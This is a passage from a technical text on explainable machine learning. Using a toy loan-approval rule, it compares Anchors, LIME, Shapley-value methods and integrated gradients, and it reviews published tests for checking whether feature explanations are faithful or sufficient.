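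There are usually too many possible rules to test them all, so Anchors builds them up one condition at a time. In each round, it extends each current rule with every possible condition and keeps the ten most precise results. To limit the number of queries, it compares a leading rule with the rival that could still turn out to be more precise, samples a few more inputs for each, and stops when the rival can't be better by more than a small margin.

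To decide whether a promising rule is precise enough, Anchors keeps sampling inputs that satisfy it until the lower confidence bound on its precision is above τ, which makes the rule an anchor, or the upper bound is below τ, in which case Anchors rejects the rule. Suppose that every sampled applicant with an income gets the loan. If the true precision were only 95%, the probability of 59 approvals in a row would be just under 5%, so such a run would be reasonable evidence that the precision is higher. Anchors calculates its bounds differently, but the principle is the same. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of the original input has a precision of 100%.

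An anchor thus means only that exceptions are rare under the perturbation distribution, whereas a sufficient reason allows none. Suppose the method draws applicants from a population in which 90% have an income, 30% have a guarantor and 40% have debt, all independently. It explains the approval of a woman with a guarantor, no debt and no income. Only 4% of applicants with a guarantor have debt and no income, so "has a guarantor" has a precision of 96% and becomes her anchor. But if she took on debt, she would lose the loan. Her sufficient reason includes her lack of debt, which the anchor leaves out because few other applicants with a guarantor depend on it. If all eight combinations were equally likely, the precision would fall to 75%, and Anchors would find the correct reason. A solver with access to the rule would find the exception under either distribution.

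Anchors also tend to remain precise on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested nine combinations of datasets and models with simulated users. Anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7% on the test cases they covered, compared with 65.7% to 81.0% for a user who applied LIME's linear models to every case. Two of the nine averages were below 95%, which is possible because the guarantee holds only for the distribution the method samples from. The anchors' average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%.

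A study with 26 students gave more mixed results. After one explanation of a model that predicted people's incomes, students given a LIME explanation made a prediction in 89.2% of cases and were right in 68.3% of those. Students given an anchor made a prediction in only 43.1% of cases, but those predictions were always right. After a second explanation, the predictions made with LIME were right slightly more often, at 89.9% compared with 87.4% for anchors. For a model that predicted rearrest, the two methods were about equal after one explanation, but anchors were well ahead after two.

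Anchors are least useful when a decision is close. The income model gave one man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor had to include nine of his 12 recorded characteristics, so it applied to almost nobody else.

### What theory proves about Anchors on text

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, studied Anchors on text classifiers so simple that the right explanation is known in advance. The classifiers take a document as a list of word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily. They analysed an exhaustive version of Anchors that examines every possible rule, keeps the shortest ones that are precise enough and picks the most precise of these.

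If the classifier ignores a word, the exhaustive version never includes it in an anchor, although the actual software sometimes does. For a linear classifier, the theory predicts that the anchor contains only words that favour the decision, added in order of their coefficient multiplied by their rarity until the rule is precise enough.

An anchor can also omit a word that the classifier's answer depends on, if the word is repeated. For example, one classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly consists of those two words. But if "very" occurs five times in the review, the anchor omits it, although the answer depends on it just as much. By default, the software tests a candidate rule by keeping the rule's words and replacing each of the remaining words with a meaningless token with probability one half. The chance that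 all five occurrences of "very" are replaced is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so the rule "contains 'good'" is about 97% precise and passes the 95% threshold. With four occurrences, the chance is about 6% and the rule fails. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed the effect by running the software 100 times on each version of the review. LIME's text version would not have this problem, because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

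They also compared the software's anchors with the theoretical ranking of words for linear classifiers on three sets of reviews. They measured the overlap between the two sets of words on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, but 0.35 for Yelp reviews and 0.32 for IMDB reviews. Among reviews that were difficult for the classifier, it rose to between 0.59 and 0.82. They attribute the difference to chance. When a classifier is very confident, many short rules are precise enough, and the software picks one of them roughly at random. Anchors can therefore be least reproducible when the classifier is most confident.

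The theory covers an idealised search, but it also has some implications for more complicated models. Near one document, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, with its gradients as the coefficients. For networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap between the anchors and the words with the highest gradients, adjusted for rarity, was between 0.45 and 0.76. Someone with access to the gradients could often get a similar list of words faster, without random sampling.

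### Proposed repairs

Several repairs are meant to make the random inputs more realistic. For tables, Anchors keeps the values in the rule fixed and takes the remaining values together from a real row. This preserves the correlations among them, though they can still clash with the fixed values. For text, the original paper replaced words with similar ones of the same part of speech. The official software uses the meaningless token by default but can use the language model BERT to fill the gaps instead, and Lopardo and colleagues found that their results still held with BERT. Their shorter paper, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), notes that the software also differs from the original paper by looking for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage. Reports of an anchor should therefore include the settings that produced it.

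Unrealistic inputs sometimes reveal more than realistic ones. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a system answered "dog" when asked which animal was in a picture, and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?". A sample of sensible questions might have missed this flaw. But a precision calculated largely from nonsense questions is weak evidence of how the system handles the questions people ask.

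Other repairs give the reader more information. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested reporting how well LIME's linear model fits the sample. This would have alerted readers to the weak fit for the loan rule (R² of 0.73), but not to the problem with A, where the fit was perfect but uninformative. An analyst can also repeat the method with different seeds and show the spread of the coefficients, as Garreau and von Luxburg did with 100 runs. The spread reveals sampling noise but not a bad kernel width, because every run uses the same width.

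Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the models that could have produced the decision to a less complex set. By this standard, anchors are uninformative about a decision tree of unlimited size, because such a tree could reverse its decision in many tiny regions whose total probability stays below the 5% of exceptions that an anchor allows. Anchors become informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow.

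This standard is demanding, since real trees are limited in size and an applicant may care only about her own decision. But it does show that a single explanation leaves something out. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers should either disclose how simple or stable the model is, or attest that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

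## Scoring the inputs with Shapley values and gradients

With LIME, the analyst chooses how much weight to give each altered input, and for the loan rule no single choice works for both A and B. Shapley values use fixed weights. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP, from 2017, made them one of the most popular ways to explain a model. Here the features are the players, and they divide the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output.

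### Averaging over every order

Suppose a clerk reads out B's answers one at a time. After each answer, a colleague works out what share of the applicants who fit the answers so far get the loan, counting all eight possible applicants equally. The share starts at 0.625, because five of the eight get the loan, and ends at 1. Each answer gets credit for the change it brings, but the change depends on what the colleague already knows:

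| Order of reading | Income | Guarantor | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, guarantor, debt | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| income, debt, guarantor | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| guarantor, income, debt | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| guarantor, debt, income | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| debt, income, guarantor | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| debt, guarantor, income | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| **Average** | **0.417** | **0.042** | **−0.083** |

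The averages are B's Shapley values. They add up to 0.375, which is 1 − 0.625.

A set S of revealed features is a *coalition*, and the expected output once they are known is its value, v(S). With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to the coalition. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

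For applicant A, the formula gives 0.208 for income and 0.083 each for her guarantor and her lack of debt. All three are relevant to her approval and get positive scores, whereas LIME with the narrowest weighting gave them zero. B's scores are less satisfactory, because his guarantor gets a small positive score and his debt a negative one, although neither is relevant to his approval.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties, or axioms, that only Shapley values satisfy together:

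- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the output minus the average output. In the SHAP literature, this is "local accuracy".
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score, as A's guarantor and lack of debt do.
- *Uninformativeness*: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.

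The third axiom does not apply to B's guarantor, because having a guarantor raises the share of approvals from 0.625 to 0.75 when the colleague knows nothing else. The axioms are about v, so the third would apply only if the guarantor added nothing to any coalition, including those without B's income. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a proof that the scores are unique, but they are unique only for a given choice of v.

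### What it means to hide a feature

Most models cannot run with an answer missing, so the analyst has to decide what replaces the hidden ones. The usual choices are:

- *Marginal*: draw the hidden answers from the population, without regard to the revealed ones.
- *Conditional*: draw them only from people who share the revealed answers.
- *Baseline*: take them from one fixed reference input.

The marginal and conditional versions agree for the loan rule because all eight applicants are equally likely, so one answer gives no information about another. They differ when features are correlated. Suppose a second bank looks only at income, half of its applicants have an income, and the same half have a guarantor. For an applicant with both, the marginal scores are 0.5 for income and 0 for the guarantor. The conditional scores are 0.25 each, because learning that she has a guarantor shows that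 she also has an income.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". An applicant who wants to know what the bank's model used needs the marginal version. This version is also SHAP's usual default and is easier to estimate, but like LIME, it may query the model about people who do not exist.

With a baseline, the scores depend on which reference applicant is chosen. If she answers no to all three questions, B's scores are 0.833 for income, 0.333 for his guarantor and −0.167 for his debt. If she has debt but neither income nor guarantor, his scores are 1, 0 and 0, which match the relevant features exactly. An analyst would need to know the rule to see that the second reference suits B better. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), by critics of the method, reports that in initial experiments baselines caused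 even more problems than the original definition.

The scores also depend on which output the analyst explains. The single neuron from earlier makes the same decisions as the loan rule by comparing a total with a threshold. This total is a linear function, so the marginal score of each feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. B's scores for the total are 1 for income, 0.5 for his guarantor and −0.5 for his debt. His guarantor's score is therefore half his income's score for the total, but only a tenth of it for the decision.

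### Estimating the scores, and computing them for trees

The formula has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each feature, so programs usually estimate it. KernelSHAP does this with a weighted regression like LIME's. It chooses some coalitions and finds the value of each by filling in the hidden features from a set of background examples and averaging the model's answers. It then fits a linear model to these values, with one coefficient per feature. A coalition of s features gets the weight

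(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. This weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so KernelSHAP makes the fit exact for those two. With many features, very small and very large coalitions get far more weight than those in between.

If KernelSHAP uses every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For the loan rule, the six coalitions between the empty and full ones each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit for B is again 0.417, 0.042 and −0.083. The user doesn't have to choose a kernel width. But when there are too many coalitions to try, KernelSHAP samples them, and the user can't tell from one run how far its estimates are from the true scores.

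TreeSHAP computes exact scores for decision trees without going through the coalitions. It considers one background applicant and one leaf of the tree at a time. A mixture of B's answers and the background applicant's reaches the leaf only if a specific set of *a* answers comes from B and another set of *b* answers comes from the background applicant. The leaf then adds (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)! times its value to the score of each of the *a* features, and subtracts *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)! times its value from the score of each of the *b* features.

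Suppose the bank's tree tests income first and the background applicant answers no to everything. A mixture reaches the leaf "income, approve" only if it takes B's answer on income, so income gains 1. To reach "no income, guarantor, no debt, approve", it must take B's answer on the guarantor and the background applicant's answers on income and debt. The guarantor therefore gains 1/3, while income and debt lose 1/6 each. The totals are 0.833 for income, 0.333 for the guarantor and −0.167 for debt, matching the baseline scores above. If TreeSHAP averages over all eight background applicants, it gets B's original scores. For a model that adds up the outputs of many trees, TreeSHAP adds up the scores from each tree, as the additivity axiom allows. The work grows with the size of the trees and the number of background examples, but it doesn't double with every feature.

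Neural networks in general have no such shortcut. By the efficiency axiom, subtracting the sum of B's three scores from his decision gives the average decision, 0.625, and therefore the number of applicants who get the loan. So a fast method for computing exact scores for every network would also be a fast method for counting the inputs that a network accepts. Networks can encode any logical formula, and counting a formula's solutions is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. Computer scientists consider such counting even harder than deciding whether a solution exists. A small background dataset makes the average output easy to calculate, but the number of coalitions still doubles with each feature.

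### Proving bounds on the scores

A hardness result is about the worst case, and some networks may be much easier. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) presented VeriSHAP, a program that proves upper and lower bounds on a network's Shapley values and tightens them until they meet. It saves work by handling many coalitions together as a group. For each group, it uses bound propagation, a technique from neural network verifiers, to find limits on how much a feature can add to any coalition in the group. It then multiplies these limits by the group's total weight and adds up the results for all groups.

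B's debt shows how this works, if we assume that the verifier finds the tightest possible limits. Debt can be added to four coalitions of the other features, and it changes their value by between −0.25 and 0, so its score must lie in that range. VeriSHAP splits these coalitions by whether they contain income. Debt adds exactly 0 to those with income, so that half needs no further splitting. It adds between −0.25 and −0.125 to those without income. Each half has a total weight of 1/2, so the score is between −0.125 and −0.0625. Splitting the half without income by guarantor gives the exact score of −0.083.

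A group's total weight is easy to compute. If the group fixes s features, r of them as members of the coalition, the weight is 1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)], however many coalitions the group contains. For a linear model, VeriSHAP finishes without splitting, because each feature adds the same amount to every coalition. Networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, consist of linear pieces, so a few splits may be enough to isolate groups in which the network is linear.

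Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on networks trained on common tabular datasets, with 100 background examples and a limit of ten minutes per input. For up to 2²⁰ coalitions (about a million), a program that tries them all was faster. Beyond that, the program ran out of memory, while VeriSHAP obtained exact scores for up to 2²⁵ coalitions (about 33 million) in a median of 316 seconds. On a sonar dataset with 2⁶⁰ coalitions, VeriSHAP took a median of 13 seconds to prove bounds whose margin on either side was at most 10% of the network's output. It did not reduce the margin to 1% within the time limit.

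In another test, the program explained how strongly a network scored a handwritten 2 as a 4. It divided the image into 64 regions, which form more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, and found the exact scores in 34 seconds. This was possible because the network's output was the same for large groups of coalitions. The test also used a baseline of zeros, so each coalition had only one output instead of an average over 100 examples.

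The number of features does not reliably predict how long a proof will take. VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, which cover hepatitis C, lung cancer and online news. The network's activation function also affects the time. Exact scores for a mushroom dataset took 25 seconds with ReLU units but 670 seconds with smoothly curved tanh units.

A single run of KernelSHAP is much faster than VeriSHAP. But when Boetius and colleagues repeated it 100 times to see how much its estimates varied, the runs took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, longer than VeriSHAP needed to compute the exact scores. Exact scores also make it possible to compare estimators, and the newer LeverageSHAP came closer to them than KernelSHAP did. Proved bounds are a real improvement for an analyst who needs to know how wrong a score could be, but they only establish the value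 of an average, not whether that average is a good explanation.

### When exact scores disagree with relevance

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. Their main example is a decision tree with four yes/no features. For one input, three features together form the only sufficient reason for the prediction, and each has a score of −0.120. The fourth is irrelevant, yet its score of 0.172 is the largest in absolute value.

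To find out how common this is, they computed the scores for all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features, at all 16 inputs of each. They reported the share of functions with at least one problematic input. Their counts also give the share of inputs:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
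| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

So small non-zero scores for irrelevant features, like those of B, are normal. Serious reversals are much rarer when counted by input instead of by function. Models learned from data are not a random draw from all possible functions, so the rates in practice could be higher or lower.

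A model with two inputs is enough to produce a reversal. Suppose it outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 0 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone fixes the output and x₂ is irrelevant. This is one of a family of examples from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. With all four inputs equally likely, the coalitions have these values:

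| Known | Nothing | x₁ | x₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

x₁ lowers the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0. x₂ lowers the expected output by 1 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its score is −0.5. x₁ therefore gets no credit even though it determines the output, and x₂ accounts for the whole difference from the average output despite being irrelevant.

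One reply is that such examples depend on treating classes as numbers. If 0, 1 and 4 are only codes for three classes, their average means nothing. Recoding class 4 as 2 changes the scores to 0.25 and −0.25, although the classifier is the same. A sensible analyst would instead explain whether the input belongs to class 1, and the scores would then be 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as they should be. *The Explanation Game* (2025), by the same critics, acknowledges that the use of classifiers in their earlier work could seem "somewhat artificial".

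This reply answers the two-input example when it is treated as a classifier, but not the whole objection. If 0, 1 and 4 are real quantities, such as interest rates, nobody can recode them. The loan rule has only two outcomes, yet B's debt still gets a non-zero score. Létoffé and colleagues also showed that such problems occur in arbitrarily many yes/no classifiers and in models whose output changes smoothly with the input.

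A better defence is that the scores measure how much each answer moves the expected output, averaged over different states of knowledge. Someone who knows only that B has a guarantor should think his approval more likely. Relevance, by contrast, depends on what guarantees the decision. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), the critics define a score as "misleading" when it disagrees with relevance. The counts in the table therefore measure how often the two definitions disagree, not how often a reader draws a false conclusion.

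Still, readers have some reason to think that a nonzero score means a feature influenced the prediction. Strumbelj and Kononenko, two early advocates of Shapley explanations, promised in a 2010 paper quoted by Marques-Silva and Huang that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a score of 0. B could reasonably but wrongly conclude from his −0.083 that his debt had an influence and that he was lucky to get the loan despite it. In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues called for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. That is fair for studies that used the scores to decide which features a particular decision depended on, but it goes too far for studies that used them only to describe average effects.

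### Scores that respect relevance

The critics keep Shapley's formula, but Marques-Silva faults the game, which defines v as an expected output. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) therefore redefines v(S) as 1 if the features in S are enough to determine the decision and 0 if they are not. A feature then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-input example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, however the classes are coded.

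In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023), Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey proposed a simpler score, the share of all sufficient reasons that contain the feature. They illustrated it with a small model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. One man's prediction had two sufficient reasons: his education with his working hours, and his education with his marital status. Education therefore scores 1, while working hours and marital status each score 0.5. LIME and SHAP both gave a non-zero score to his family relationship, which was irrelevant, and neither showed that education mattered most. Yu and colleagues also defined a weighted version, in which a feature gets less credit for appearing in a longer reason.

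For the loan rule, the methods compare as follows:

| Score | A: income | A: guarantor | A: no debt | B: income | B: guarantor | B: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.042 | −0.083 |
| Shapley values of the new game | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of sufficient reasons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted share | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

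All three logic-based scores are correct for B. For A, her income is four times as important as her guarantor, twice as important or equally important, depending on the score. Logic determines which features get zero, but not how to divide the credit among the rest. The scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature made a decision less likely.

These scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. Computing a score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would also decide relevance, so no such score can be easy to compute in general. Yu and colleagues approximate their score by listing explanations until time runs out. They search for contrastive explanations and collect the sufficient reasons found along the way, because in their experience this produces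 many reasons early.

The critics built a tool called nuSHAP, which estimates the new game's scores by sampling. When the model is too complex to analyse, nuSHAP checks whether features are sufficient using only recorded inputs and outputs. Suppose the records cover every kind of applicant except C, who has a guarantor, a debt and no income. Everyone in the records who has a guarantor gets the loan, so the tool would treat B's guarantor as sufficient and give it a positive score.

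Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings of the most important features with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on images of digits. Their conclusion that the rankings were essentially uncorrelated is too strong, because the average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a dataset about irises. A low overlap also doesn't show which tool is right, since the two estimate different quantities.

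### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

An analyst with access to gradients can score features without trying any coalitions. For an image, she computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel and displays the gradients' sizes as a *saliency map*. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced the method for image classifiers in 2013. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is far less computation than SHAP needs.

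However, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so a saliency map would give the input no importance, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

The same thing happens with applicant A. A small network can reproduce the loan rule with the formula

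1 − ReLU(1 − income − ReLU(guarantor − debt))

where 1 stands for "yes" and "approve". For A, the outer ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, and a small change to any answer leaves it at 0. All three gradients are therefore zero. Flipping her answers one at a time failed for the same reason: she has more than she needs.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoid this by looking at the whole way from a baseline input x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is

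(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

which is the change in the feature multiplied by its average gradient along the straight line between the two inputs. For f, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full difference between f(2) and f(0). With several features, the scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, much like Shapley values with a baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a number of points along the line.

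The baseline matters as much for integrated gradients as it does for SHAP. If A's reference applicant answers no to every question, integrated gradients give 0.5 to her income, 0.5 to her guarantor and 0 to her lack of debt, because she and the reference applicant give the same answer about debt. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel in an image a score of zero, even if the network recognises the object by its dark parts. If the reference applicant has debt and nothing else, the scores become 0.667 for income and 0.167 each for the guarantor and the lack of debt.

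Neither method is a proof, although both use the network's weights, because even integrated gradients cover only one line of inputs. Suppose another bank ignores debt and lends to anyone with an income or a guarantor, using the network 1 − ReLU(1 − income − ReLU(guarantor)). With the reference applicant who answers no to everything, A's integrated gradients are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because nobody on the line between the two applicants has any debt. But A's guarantor alone would get her the loan at this bank, while at the first bank she would also have to stay out of debt.

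## Testing an indirect explanation

Integrated gradients give applicant A the same scores at two banks that treat her debt differently. An analyst who has computed such scores therefore still has to check whether they support her conclusion. She can use several tests, most of which need only queries to the model. Each can be informative, but nearly all can also pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

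### Fidelity on fresh samples

The simplest test measures fidelity on inputs that were not used to produce the explanation. This can reveal a surrogate that matches the model on the sample used to fit it but fails elsewhere.

A surrogate's fidelity depends on who is in the sample. The surrogate "Approve anyone with an income" is wrong only for people who have a guarantor but neither an income nor debt. Suppose 90% of applicants have an income, 30% have a guarantor and 40% have debt, all independently. The surrogate is then wrong for 1.8% of applicants (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6), so its fidelity is 98.2%. Among applicants without an income, its fidelity is only 82%. Even "Approve everyone" reaches 91.8% overall, so high fidelity means little until the analyst compares it with that of a constant answer.

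A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still use the wrong features. Suppose a bank looks only at income, and its applicants have either both an income and a guarantor or neither. The rule "approve anyone with a guarantor" agrees with the bank about every real applicant, and testing it on new applicants from the same population won't reveal the mistake. Testing it on an invented applicant with a guarantor and no income would. Günther and colleagues point out that an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output is also perfectly faithful.

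### Repeated runs and neighbouring inputs

Repeating a sampling-based method such as LIME with different seeds reveals its sampling noise. If the top feature changes from run to run, one run is not enough to identify it. But a method can also be consistently wrong. Flipping A's answers one at a time, for example, involves no randomness but still gives a wrong explanation.

The analyst can also keep the method fixed and change the input slightly. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if, for any two inputs within a distance r of the original, their explanations differ by at most δ times the distance between those inputs. If the explanations vary widely, the reader can't assume that hers applies to similar people.

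However, a correct explanation sometimes has to change abruptly between similar inputs. Applicants A and B differ only in debt, but A has two sufficient reasons and B has one, and the exact SHAP score for income doubles from 0.208 for A to 0.417 for B. A test that penalised such changes would favour LIME with equal weights, which gives both applicants the same explanation even though it is wrong for B.

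### Removing the highest-scored features

If a feature matters, changing it should affect the output. In a removal test, the analyst replaces the values of the highest-scored features, records how far the output falls, and compares this with the effect of replacing randomly chosen features.

The test works for B. SHAP ranks his income first, and he loses the loan without it. SHAP also ranks A's income first, but she would still get the loan without it because she has a guarantor and no debt. This result would count against the explanation, even though A's income is enough to guarantee her approval.

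Keeping the highest-scored features fixed and varying the others avoids this problem. All four applicants who share A's income get the loan, compared with three of the four who share her guarantor. Removing features is a good way to test whether changing them can reverse a decision, and keeping them fixed is a good way to test whether they are enough to produce it. An analyst who uses the wrong test may reject a correct answer to her question.

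The replacement values matter too. If she "removes" answers by setting them to no, removing A's answer about debt changes nothing, because it is already no. If she covers part of a photograph with a grey square, the square itself may lower the model's output even though the covered part was unimportant.

### Randomising the model's weights

Someone with access to the weights can replace them with random numbers and recompute the explanation. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the trained network learned.

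Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and measured how similar the saliency maps remained. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on random ones. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed when the higher layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation maps can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, so the study was a good reason not to judge a map by its appearance.

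The test can be unfair to a method if the images leave little room for the maps to differ. For example, if each picture shows one bright object on an empty background, even a random network has nothing else to respond to, so similar maps could be correct for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of tasks had similarly confounded the original results, so some of the conclusions might reflect the tasks more than the methods.

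Passing the test also proves little. In the small network that reproduces the loan rule, all three gradients are zero for A, and random weights would often make them non-zero. The gradients pass because they depend on the weights, but they don't explain why A got the loan.

### Agreement between methods

An analyst with no correct answer to compare against may check whether several explanation methods agree. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked data scientists what they regarded as disagreement and turned the answers into measures. These include the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and whether the features have the same order and signs. The six methods they tested on four datasets often disagreed. Data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations often relied on ad hoc rules of thumb.

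Methods can disagree without any of them having failed. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that many methods can be understood as approximations of the model around an input. We should expect methods that approximate it over different regions to give different results. For A, the narrowest version of LIME gives zeros and SHAP gives three positive scores, and both results are correct for what each method measures.

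Agreement between methods can be just as misleading. For B, LIME with equal weights and SHAP both rank income first, count his guarantor in his favour and count his debt against him. Neither his guarantor nor his debt is relevant to his approval, so an analyst who took this agreement as confirmation would be mistaken.

### Checking an explanation with a solver

With a formal representation of the model, the analyst can use a solver to search for counterexamples to an explanation. If the explanation of A's approval is "guarantor", the solver can return applicant C as a counterexample. "Income and guarantor" has no counterexample, but dropping each feature in turn shows that the guarantor is unnecessary. This leaves "income", which has no counterexample and no unnecessary features.

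Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used this procedure to assess LIME and Anchors. One of their examples is a tiny model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, Anchors explained the answer "reptile" with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. All four are also true of a toad in the same dataset, but the model classifies the toad as an amphibian. The model doesn't use hair or teeth. A proved reason for the viper has six conditions, including having a tail, which the toad lacks.

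The main experiment used boosted trees, a type of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model on each of five tabular datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three. They then used LIME and Anchors to explain the model's decision for every distinct row, between 778 and 5,579 per dataset. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) later added results for SHAP. "Not sufficient" in the table means that the solver found a counterexample. The explanations in neither group of columns were sufficient but included unnecessary features.

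| Dataset | Not sufficient: LIME | Anchors | SHAP | Sufficient and minimal: LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% | 30.8% | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| Lending (bad loans) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

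The results for Lending are probably so much better because that model's decisions are simple. After Ignatiev and colleagues repaired or shortened the anchors, the proved reasons for Lending averaged 1.4 features out of nine, hardly more than the 1.3 in the original anchors. For German credit, the proved reasons averaged 9.0 features out of 21 but the original anchors only 2.2, which is too few to be sufficient when a decision depends on nine.

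The check needs only one call to the solver, which took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average. Repairing a faulty anchor took longer, 8.26 seconds on average for German credit, because the program has to test the features one at a time. It tries to drop the features outside the original explanation first, which helps keep the original features in the repaired version.

LIME and SHAP score features without guaranteeing that the top-scoring ones are sufficient for the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues set the number of features LIME listed, based on the size of a proved reason, and then tested whether the list was sufficient. The results show that people shouldn't read such a list as a sufficient reason, but they don't show that the scores are miscalculated.

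### Which inputs should count

An anchor comes closer to a claim of sufficiency, but it is only required to have high precision on inputs drawn from some distribution. A single counterexample therefore shows that the anchor's conditions are not sufficient, but not that the anchor fails this requirement. Ignatiev accepts that the negative results assume that an explanation should hold over the entire input space.

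Knowing how common the exceptions are would be more informative. Ignatiev describes an experiment that estimated this for neural networks with two-valued weights, using a model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a set of constraints has. Anchors had estimated the precision of the tested explanations at about 0.99. The counter's average estimates were 0.67 for Adult, 0.75 for recidivism and 0.87 for Lending. Counting only inputs near the original one raised them to 0.81, 0.80 and 0.92.

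These estimates are rough, because the solution counts could in theory be off by up to 80%, although the counter is usually much more accurate. The estimates also give every input equal weight, while Anchors takes its random values from real rows, where some values are much more common than others. Part of the gap may therefore come from measuring precision over two different populations. The gap still matters, because a reader who sees "0.99" may not know which population the figure refers to.

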